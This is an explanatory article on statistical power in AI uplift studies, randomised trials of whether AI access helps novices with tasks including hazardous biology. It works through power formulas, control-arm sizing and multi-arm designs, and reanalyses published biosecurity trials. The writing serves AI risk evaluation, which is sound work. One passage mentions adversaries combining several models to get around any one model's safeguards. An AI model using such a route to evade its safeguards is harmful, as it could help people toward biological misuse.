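# Statistical power in AI uplift studies with several model and tool arms

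## What is an uplift study, and why add arms for more models and tools?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give the AI to some participants but not others, set everyone the same task, and compare how many succeed. Governments and AI companies use such studies to judge, among other things, whether a chatbot would help someone with little training do something dangerous that they could not do with a search engine alone. The same design works for harmless tasks such as programming or legal work.

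People who misuse AI have no reason to use only one chatbot, so testers would like to study combinations of models and tools. But each combination needs its own group of participants. These studies tend to be small, and small groups produce noisy results.

The word "uplift" implies an improvement, although access to AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer for that reason, after interviewing 16 people who run such experiments. Organisations also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to changes between model versions. The broad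 sense is the useful one for statistical purposes. In that sense, uplift is the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated control. The control needs to be stated because every control group has some technology available, and the same AI will show a larger uplift over a group with only a library than over one with a good search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week uplift trial in which 153 novices worked without human guidance in a fully equipped biology laboratory, using harmless stand-ins for hazardous work.

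- **Random assignment.** A computer program placed each person in one of two arms (an arm is a group of participants with the same set of models and tools). If people chose for themselves, the AI group might simply attract the keener or more able ones. After random assignment only chance separates the groups, and statisticians know how to calculate what chance can do.
- **A control arm.** Its members had the ordinary internet, with chatbots and AI-written search summaries blocked. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) before the assignment, so the course cannot explain a difference between the arms.
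- **A task with a success criterion.** Assessors who did not know which arm a sample came from checked it against written thresholds. The main outcome was all or nothing: a participant either completed three core tasks or did not.

The estimate of uplift is the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the control arm. Many researchers prefer to divide the AI arm's rate by the control arm's, which gives the risk ratio.

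### The statistics in one invented example

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task, 50 with only the internet (the control arm) and 50 with the internet and a chat model (the AI arm). Ten succeed in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm. The base rate (the share of the control arm that succeeds) is 20%, and the AI arm's success rate is 40%. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 2.

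How seriously should anyone take that? Imagine that the AI were useless and that everyone had a 30% chance of success in either arm. About a third of such studies would still end with a gap of five people or more, in one direction or the other, purely because of who landed where and who had a good day. This is sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size, and for a difference between two success rates it is

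$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C} + \frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_A$ are the success rates in the control and AI arms and $n_C$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of people in them. In the example it comes to 8.9 percentage points. The numbers of people sit under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many participants. Most of the trouble with extra arms follows from this.

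Researchers use a significance test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. They choose a significance level in advance, usually 5%, which is the rate of false alarms they will accept when the AI has no effect. In the example, chance would produce a gap of 20 points or more in about 3% of studies, so the result is significant at the 5% level.

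That 3% counts gaps in both directions, which makes the test two-sided. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the AI's favour, so it needs a smaller gap for significance, roughly 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. If 18 people had succeeded in the AI arm instead of 20, the probability would be 3.7% on a one-sided test and 7.5% on a two-sided one, so the choice of test would decide whether the result was significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues registered a one-sided test beforehand because their hypothesis had a direction. That seems fair for a question about misuse, as long as researchers choose the test before they see the data. But a one-sided test can never establish that AI made people do worse, which may well happen when a novice trusts a confident wrong answer.

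A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers ran the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5 to 37.5 points, so the study has found an effect, but that effect could be trivial or very large. Intervals matter even more when a result is not significant. With 14 successes in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm, the difference is far from significant, but the interval runs from about −9 to +25 points. That range includes an AI that doubles the success rate, so the result does not show that there is no uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a claim of safety should rest on an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies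 inside bounds that the researchers set beforehand.

Power, which is calculated when planning a study, is the probability that the study will give a significant result if a true effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without AI and 40% with it. With 50 people per arm and a two-sided test at 5%, the power is about 59%, so about two in five such studies would not find a significant effect even though the AI doubles the success rate. A one-sided test raises the power to about 71%.

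Planners often ask instead for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a stated power, conventionally 80%. As a rule of thumb, it is 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 to reach the significance threshold and another 0.84 so that four in five repeats of the study would exceed that threshold. In the example, it is about 26 percentage points, a rise from 20% to 46%. If the AI actually raised success only to 35%, the study would miss the effect about three times in five.

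Power also depends heavily on the base rate. If each arm still has 50 people and the AI again doubles the success rate, but from 5% to 10%, the researchers expect two or three successes in one arm and five in the other, and the power is 15% at best. Very low base rates also make ratios unreliable. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance as the main measure of uplift, and when the unassisted score is zero, they interpret the infinite ratio as a sign that the AI has created a new capability. But a control arm in which none of 50 people succeed is compatible with a true base rate of up to about 6%, so the infinite ratio may be due more to the size of the control arm than to the AI.

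These conventions are not fixed, and the advice in the field conflicts. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and ask for 95% power at the 5% level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false positives in a young field, and sets the significance level for novel claims at 0.5%. A study with a fixed number of participants cannot satisfy both. In the example, requiring 95% power raises the minimum detectable effect from 26 points to about 34, while the stricter significance level cuts the power to detect a doubling from 59% to about 26%.

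*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects statistical power as a goal for uplift studies and argues for rich description of where people go wrong. Such description is useful, but testers can't use it to determine whether a difference between two groups is more than chance. A randomised trial can also collect it, as Hong and colleagues did by tracking participants step by step.

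### Why testers want more arms

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that studies of a single chat model miss what people do when they have several, such as checking one model's answer against another's. They gave their AI group a range of chat models and a research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a report. Most of the group tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The researchers also worry that an adversary could combine capabilities from several models, or get around the safeguards of any one of them.

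Chat models are only part of the picture. Vaccaro and colleagues list other conditions that could amplify harmful uplift and that studies should vary where possible:

- retrieval, which lets a model look things up in a collection of documents;
- agentic wrappers, software that lets a model carry out a chain of steps by itself;
- more computing time per answer;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on specialist material;
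- practice, for the people using the model.

Specialist software also belongs on the list. Hong and colleagues note that biology-specific AI systems have appeared since their trial, and they caution against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate for models with added tools.

New models also arrive while a study is running. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. GPT-5 became available to the AI arm on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison with the control arm can remain valid if such a change reaches all the AI users alike. But the estimate then measures the effect of access to a changing set of models over the study period. After a study ends, people will also ask about models it left out. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking "why don't you try model X or Y?"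 Unlike rerunning a benchmark, testing another model in a human study would take a new group of participants.

The number of possible arms grows quickly with the number of tools. A study might have five optional tools: a chat model, a second chat model from another company, a research agent, a coding agent and a piece of specialist software. Each is either available or not, so there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations, from no tools (the control arm) to all five. Ten of the 32 are pairs. If 100 participants were spread evenly over all the combinations, each combination would get about three people. If every tool also came in an old and a new version, with at most one version of each per arm, there would be $3^5 = 243$ combinations.

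Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies also record how well the AI does the task alone. For tasks on a computer, measuring this requires no participants.

### A separate arm or a bundle

Testers can add another tool in two ways. Suppose the researchers in the invented example want to add a research agent to their chat model.

The researchers can give the agent its own arm. The 100 participants then split into three groups of about 33: internet only, chat model, and research agent. The researchers can compare each tool with the control arm and with the other tool, but each success rate is estimated from about 33 people instead of 50.

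Researchers can instead give the agent to the existing AI arm, whose members use both tools as they please. This bundled design keeps each arm at 50 participants, but the researchers can't tell which tool mattered. If the bundle produces 20 points of uplift, the data are equally consistent with the chat model causing all of it, the agent causing all of it, or each tool being useless without the other.

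Researchers mostly can't tell from usage logs which part of a bundle caused an effect, because participants were randomly assigned the bundle but chose what to use within it. A person who is stuck may try every tool, which makes heavy use look harmful, while a skilled person may pick the best tool, which makes that tool look better than it is. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was added to the bundle halfway through data collection. They report that 11% of participants used it and that it had no significant impact on the results. This is weak evidence about the model, because few participants used it and those who did chose to.

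A bundle can do worse than its best component, because people can waste hours on a poor tool or talk themselves out of a right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them. So a disappointing result for a bundle doesn't prove that every tool in it would be ineffective on its own.

Bundles can also mix AI access with other changes, such as a better interface or additional training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against this. If the research agent comes with a tutorial that the control arm doesn't get, the uplift estimate includes the tutorial's effect.

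To find out whether the tools help more together than the sum of their separate effects, researchers need four arms: neither tool, the chat model, the agent, and both. They then estimate the interaction, which is the agent's uplift among people who have the chat model minus its uplift among people who do not. This uses four success rates from 25 people each, whereas the original comparison used two from 50 each. Each rate has twice the variance and there are twice as many rates, so the standard error doubles. Detecting an interaction as big as the original effect therefore takes about four times as many participants, the same multiple that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives for planning.

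The better design depends on the decision the study will inform. A government that wants to know whether today's tools together make novices more dangerous can learn a good deal from a bundle, which is a reason to start with one. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know what that model adds to the tools people already have, which requires one arm with the model and one without it.

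## How large have uplift studies been, and what effects could they detect?

Few published uplift studies on biological misuse have had more than a few dozen people in each arm, and some had five or fewer. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early RAND study, had teams plan an attack. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024), an early OpenAI study, gave planning questions to biology experts and students. Anthropic describes a laboratory pilot in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) and a planning trial in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

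The table also includes three studies from the previous section. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Zhang and colleagues worked with the company Scale AI and SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity research organisation. Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts.

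| Study | Year | Unit assigned to an arm | Arms | Number per arm | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | Team | 3 | About 4 teams | Experts' score for a written plan |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Person | 2 | 25 experts and 25 students | Graders' scores for written answers |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot | 2024 | Person | 2 | 8 people in total | Success in basic laboratory work |
| Anthropic, planning trial | 2025 | Person | 3 | 8 to 10 | Rubric score for a written plan |
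| Los Alamos pilot | 2025 | Person | 2 | 5 | Completion of a three-day laboratory task |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 2026 | Person | 2 | Several results from each person | Accuracy on biology tasks done on a computer |
| Active Site trial | 2026 | Person | 2 | 76 and 77 | Completion of three laboratory tasks |

The number of participants can be a misleading measure of a study's size. Each RAND team produced one plan, so it counts as one result, while Zhang and colleagues collected several results from each person.

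The published record is also incomplete. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, and the practitioners did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. Fifteen of the 16 were randomised trials with at least two arms. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Six studies were about biology, and the rest covered fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. These numbers are a rough guide to the field, because the researchers found many of the practitioners through other interviewees, and only one practitioner worked at an AI company.

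A study of 110 people with two equal arms has 55 people in each. The next table shows the success rate that the AI arm would need to reach on an all-or-nothing task, using the rule of thumb from the previous section (2.8 standard errors, for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test).

| People per arm | A study of that size | If 20% succeed without AI | If 5% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | OpenAI's experts, or its students | 56% | 34% |
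| 55 | The median study in the interviews, with two equal arms | 44% | 23% |
| 76 | The Active Site trial | 40% | 20% |

The typical study can reliably detect an effect when AI more than doubles a moderate success rate. When success is rare, AI has to multiply the rate by at least four. The last column is somewhat optimistic because the approximation works poorly when only a few people succeed.

### Pilots with five people or fewer per arm

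In the Los Alamos pilot, five staff members without laboratory experience used the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, while five others used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm completed the task, a risk ratio of 3.

Chance alone would also often produce this result. The standard error is no use with so few people, so the right tool is an exact test, which counts the ways the successes could have been split between the arms. This test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.52. With one success in the control arm, all five people in the AI arm would have had to succeed for the result to be significant. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, the study had about 14% power. Even if the AI had made success certain, with the same control rate, the study would have found a significant result only about three times in four.

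*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that, after a second attempt, four of five people in the AI arm and three of five in the control arm had succeeded. But its description of the second attempts adds only one person to the control arm's total, which would make two of five. With five people per arm, that difference of one person changes the control arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so the base rate is not that of people working alone. They acknowledge that the study lacked the power for significant results.

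Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. If the participants were split evenly, the AI arm could have done significantly better on a single task only if all four people with AI succeeded and all four without it failed. That became impossible once anyone in the control arm succeeded. A base rate near 100% leaves little room for the AI to improve results, so planners have to avoid tasks that are too easy as well as tasks that are too hard. Anthropic said the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

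### Anthropic's planning trials

The 2025 planning trial had two AI arms, a design few published studies have used. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One arm had basic internet resources, another also had Claude Opus 4, and a third had Claude Sonnet 4. Neither model had its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic describes this as a controlled trial but does not mention random assignment.

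The control arm scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Opus 4 arm 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 arm 42% ± 11%. Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. These are ratios of average scores, not risk ratios. A participant can score 63% on a plan that would fail, and every participant made at least one critical error.

Under thresholds Anthropic had set, uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 fell below the level that called for stricter safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to that level to rule out the need for them.

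The trial description does not explain the "±", so the precision of those ratios is unclear. The symbol commonly means the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores), half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error of the average. The table gives rough 95% intervals for the uplift under each reading, assuming nine people per arm.

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
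|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The 2.8× threshold lies inside the Opus 4 interval on every reading, so Anthropic was right not to rule out the higher risk level. The Sonnet 4 interval stays below 2.8× only if "±" means the standard deviation, so on the other two readings the trial alone could not have cleared the model. Anthropic had other reasons for clearing it, including a separate assessment by Deloitte's experts. Most of the uncertainty in both ratios comes from the control arm, because dividing by its small average magnifies any error in that average.

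Anthropic also reports uplift of 1.53× for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from an earlier round of testing rescored with Deloitte's updated rubric. The difference between 1.53× and 1.70× is much smaller than the width of these intervals. The two rounds used different models and may also have had different participants.

### Newer trials, and other developers

Anthropic has continued to run human trials, though not for every model. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control condition to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. The gap of 2.3 errors may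 reflect a real difference or chance, depending on how many people were in each arm and how much their results varied.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports only automated tests of chemical and biological risk. The company skipped uplift trials and other evaluations that need human participants because it judged Opus 4.8 no more capable than Mythos Preview. This saves participants for the models that matter most, but the conclusion about people using Opus 4.8 then depends on automated scores and the earlier trials. For the later Mythos 5.1, the human evidence came mainly from red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous help and judge what they get. Three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Red-teaming can uncover a dangerous ability, but it can't estimate uplift without a control arm.

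Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. That tally is more than a year old and omits OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because the tally covered the companies' recent models. Developers have also supported trials jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run it.

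The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has also done laboratory work with human participants. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), along with the Anthropic and Los Alamos pilots, as examples of hands-on studies that were very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both. Hong and colleagues' own study was the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

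### The Active Site trial

The study randomly assigned the 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to an internet arm (76 people) or an AI arm (77 people). The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete all three. To detect that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, they needed about 75 people per arm, and they aimed for 160 in total to allow for dropouts. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. This is the usual practice, because excluding them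 could create differences between the arms that random assignment had prevented.

Five people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the three tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the one-sided probability was 0.759. The AI arm did slightly worse, but the difference is almost no evidence of a real effect, because the interval includes both a large decrease and a large increase in completion.

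The next table compares the plan with the results. In each pair of success rates, the internet arm comes first and the AI arm second. The observed rates for assembling DNA and producing the virus are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Planned | Observed | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
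| Assembling DNA | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% and 40.4% | 6.6% and 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The planners guessed the base rate for growing cells almost exactly, but their guesses for the other two tasks were more than three times too high. The main outcome required success in all three tasks, so those errors made its expected rate too high as well.

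The table also shows how much the width of the interval depends on the base rate, even with the same 153 people. For the cell-growing task, where more than half of the internet arm succeeded, the top of the interval is 1.7 times the bottom. For all three tasks together, it is 11 times the bottom.

### How a wrong base rate removed the power

The plan assumed that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.15. If that was right and only the base rate was wrong, then with a base rate of 6.6%, the AI arm would reach about 14%. The gap between the arms would be 7.6 percentage points instead of 21.6.

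When success is rare, the standard error also falls, from about 7.2 points to about 4.9, but the expected gap falls by much more. The gap therefore shrinks from three standard errors to one and a half, which is below the 1.64 needed for significance in a one-sided test. Power falls from 90% to a little under 50%. To restore 90% power, the researchers would have needed about 270 people per arm instead of 75.

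After the trial, Hong and colleagues did their own power calculation using odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. With a 6.6% base rate, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 12% succeed with AI, and an odds ratio of 3 means about 17%. They estimated the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for 3. The effect assumed in the original plan was equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.9.

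Even those figures seem too high, because they are close to what the approximate test in the original plan would give. The researchers rightly switched to an exact test, which is stricter with small numbers, after seeing how few people had succeeded. They did so before they knew who was in which arm. Under the exact test, the power is roughly 23% for an odds ratio of 2 and 57% for 3.

Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted success rates of 12.0% with the internet and 27.0% with AI. Their 12.0% base rate was closer than the planners' but still almost twice the observed rate. If both predictions had been right, the study's power would have been about 77%. The forecasters also expected AI to more than double the success rate, and Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

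The researchers suggest larger pilots to estimate the base rate precisely, but the pilots would have to be much larger. If one person in a pilot of 20 succeeds, the true base rate could be anything from almost zero to about 25%, which includes both the planned 18.8% and the observed 6.6%. A safer approach is to calculate power for several base rates, including a pessimistic one, and check whether the study would still be worth running at the lowest.

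### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

The main result of the Active Site trial is compatible with AI either helping or hindering novices in the laboratory, so it does not support the conclusion that AI did not help. The interval runs from a ratio of 0.24, where AI would cut success by three quarters, to 2.62, where AI would multiply it by more than two and a half. It includes both the 2.15 that the researchers had planned for and the 2.25 that the forecasters expected.

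Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, people in the AI arm reached the step more often than people in the internet arm, and a later Bayesian analysis of all the tasks pointed to modest uplift. These results don't overturn the main result, but they are some evidence against a claim of zero effect.

The trial did rule out some large effects, though. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes the planned gap of 21.6 points and the forecasters' gap of 15. The same data don't exclude the planned ratio, because when hardly anyone succeeds without AI, even a doubling adds only a few points. The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models on these tasks if the worry is that a large share of novices will become capable, but not if the worry is that the small number of capable novices will double.

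The upper limit of the ratio interval, 2.62, is just below the 2.8× that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its planning trial. The comparison is unreliable because Anthropic applied its threshold to scores for written plans, and because the trial that produced this interval had only nine successes in total. One more success in the AI arm would have raised the upper limit to about 3.

The same caution applies when people compare an older null result with a newer positive one. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models, and presents its own 2025 results as an update because models had improved so much. That improvement may well explain the different results, but the earlier experiment may also have missed real uplift. To show that uplift grew, researchers would have to estimate it in both experiments,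 on comparable tasks, and test whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

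## How much power does each added arm cost?

The Active Site researchers planned for about 150 people in two arms, and expected 18.8% to succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Those rates proved too high, but they suit this example because the two-arm plan had plenty of power. Suppose the researchers had instead divided the same 150 people equally among a control arm and several AI tool arms, and compared each tool arm with the control arm using a one-sided 5% test.

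### The power formula

A single all-or-nothing result has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate, and averaging over $n$ people divides that by $n$. The two arms contain different people, so their variances add. With $n$ people in each arm, the standard error of the difference simplifies to

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}, \qquad V = p_C(1-p_C) + p_A(1-p_A)$$

If researchers split $N$ people equally among $K$ AI arms and one control arm, each arm gets $N/(K+1)$ people, so

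$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V(K+1)}{N}}$$

The minimum detectable effect is a fixed multiple of the standard error, 2.49 for this one-sided test and 2.8 for a two-sided one. Going from one AI arm to $K$ therefore multiplies the minimum detectable effect by $\sqrt{(K+1)/2}$. $V$ also changes slightly with the success rate in the AI arm, but not enough to matter here.

For a true difference $\Delta$, the power is

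$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{SE} - 1.645\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.216 and $V$ is 0.393. With one AI arm there are 75 people per arm, the standard error is 0.072, and the expected difference is 2.98 standard errors. That is 1.34 above the significance threshold, which gives 91% power. With four AI arms there are 30 people per arm, the standard error is 0.115, and the expected difference is only 1.89 standard errors, which gives 60%.

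The next table repeats the calculation for one to five AI arms. The figures are calculated from the trial's planning assumptions, and no study has published them.

| AI arms | People per arm | Minimum detectable effect, relative to one AI arm | AI success rate detectable with 80% power | Power if the AI success rate is 40.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.00 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 50 | 1.22 | 41% | 79% |
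| 3 | 37 or 38 | 1.41 | 44% | 68% |
| 4 | 30 | 1.58 | 48% | 60% |
| 5 | 25 | 1.73 | 50% | 53% |

Adding a second AI arm lowers power by 12 percentage points, and adding a fifth lowers it by 7. These figures include only the loss from having fewer participants in each arm. Correcting for multiple tests would lower power further, as would assigning teams instead of individuals to arms.

Low power for each comparison can also lead readers to think that equally effective tools differ. Suppose four AI tools all raise the success rate to 40.4%, and each has a 60% chance of a significant result. By chance alone, about two in three such studies would find a significant effect for some of the tools but not others.

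To keep 91% power for every comparison, the researchers would need to recruit 75 more people for each added AI arm, for a total of 225 people with two AI arms and 375 with four. A stricter standard requires more people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies give no better guide. At its 0.5% significance level, with a two-sided test and 80% power, that takes roughly 170 to 300 people per arm.

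Medical researchers usually have far more participants than AI uplift researchers, but they tend to add only a third arm. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* reviewed 97 trials published in the journals of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. The median sample size was 642, and 89% had just three arms.

### One shared control arm or several separate trials

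Testers could instead run a separate two-arm trial for each tool, but this is much less efficient because every trial needs its own control arm. Four such trials with 75 people per arm would take 600 people, while one trial with a shared control arm would take 375. With only 150 people in total, the four trials would have about 19 people per arm and 44% power each, compared with 60% for the trial with a shared control arm.

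*Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* gives the general formula. If a two-arm trial needs $N_2$ people and puts a share $\pi$ of them in the control arm, then a trial of $K$ treatments with a shared control needs

$$N_2 \times \left(K - (K-1)\pi\right)$$

A trial that compares $K$ treatment arms with one shared control arm needs as many people as $K$ separate trials, minus the $K-1$ control arms it saves. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* adds that a single trial also reduces the administrative work. That seems an advantage for laboratory studies, which need staff, training and ethical approval however many tools they test.

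However, sharing a control arm makes the uplift estimates correlated. If the control participants happen to do badly, every AI tool looks better than it is. In a control arm of 30 people, one fewer success raises all four uplift estimates by 3.3 percentage points. *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) derives a correlation of one half between any two such comparisons when the arms have equal sizes and variances. Four significant results against the same control arm are therefore weaker evidence than four significant results from separate trials.

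Control participants who secretly use AI would also distort every comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. According to *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, the measured effect equals the full effect multiplied by the difference between the share of the treatment arm that uses the treatment and the share of the control arm that does. If 5% of the control participants used AI as fully as the AI arms did, the effect would shrink by 5% and the study would need about 11% more people. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm reported occasional AI use, so the effect probably shrank by less than that.

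### How large should the control arm be?

Each AI arm is compared only with the control arm. Because the control arm is used in every comparison, it makes sense to put more people in it than in each AI arm.

Suppose all the arms have the same variance, with $n_0$ people in the control arm and $n_A$ in each AI arm. The variance of each comparison is proportional to $1/n_0 + 1/n_A$. Now move one person from every AI arm to the control arm, which gains $K$ people. The term $1/n_A$ rises by about $1/n_A^2$, and the term $1/n_0$ falls by about $K/n_0^2$. Such moves help until the two changes are equal, which happens when

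$$n_0 = \sqrt{K} \times n_A$$

So the control arm should be about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large as each AI arm. Dunnett recommended this ratio for studies that aim for joint confidence of about 95% or more, and credited the underlying result to earlier authors, including Finney. He found that the best ratio is slightly lower, because a larger control arm makes the comparisons less correlated.

The rule is still standard. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), which studies two-wave experiments, puts a share $1/(1+\sqrt{K})$ of the main wave in the control arm when the pilot gives no reason to treat any arm as noisier than another. With four AI arms and 150 people, that means 50 controls and 25 people in each AI arm, instead of 30 in every arm. The variance of each comparison with control is then proportional to $1/50 + 1/25 = 0.060$ instead of $1/30 + 1/30 = 0.067$, a reduction of a tenth. Equal arms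 would need 11% more people for the same precision. A formula in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Chandereng, Wei and Chappell, 2018) confirms this figure.

Cutting the variance by a tenth cuts the standard error by only about 5%, and in the worked example the gain is even smaller. The variance of an all-or-nothing result depends on the success rate, so a control arm with 18.8% success is less noisy than an AI arm with 40.4% and needs fewer extra people. Chandereng and colleagues also give a formula for unequal variances, which puts about 43 people in the control arm and 27 in each AI arm. Either this split or the equal-variance one raises the power from just under 60% to about 61%.

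The best split between arms changes again if the researchers care mainly about the risk ratio. A low success rate in the control arm makes the ratio unstable, so that arm needs more people. Statisticians usually analyse ratios on the log scale, and the same calculation on that scale gives about 69 people in the control arm and 20 in each AI arm. The square-root rule falls between the best splits for the difference and the ratio, so it is a decent compromise for a study that will report both.

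A larger control arm leaves fewer people for comparisons between the AI tools. It may also make volunteers less keen to join, because they are more likely to end up without AI. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* makes the equivalent point about patients, and cites work on multi-stage trials in which the gain from unequal arms was generally fairly small. Only 11 of the 97 British trials used uneven allocation.

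### Comparing AI arms with each other

Testers often want to know whether one AI tool gives more uplift than another, or whether adding a research agent to a chat model helps. These comparisons usually need more people than comparisons with the control arm because the expected difference, $\Delta$, is smaller. The required number of people is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

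Suppose one tool raises success from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a second tool gives half that uplift, raising it to 29.6%. With 50 people per arm, the study has 79% power to detect the first tool's effect against the control arm, but only 31% power to detect the difference between the two tools. Reaching 80% power takes about 52 people per arm for the first comparison and about 240 for the second. The second needs more than four times as many people because halving the difference quadruples the required sample, and success rates closer to 50% are noisier.

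That calculation still uses a one-sided test. Testers rarely know in advance which of two models will help people more, so a two-sided test would usually be fairer. It would need about 300 people per arm.

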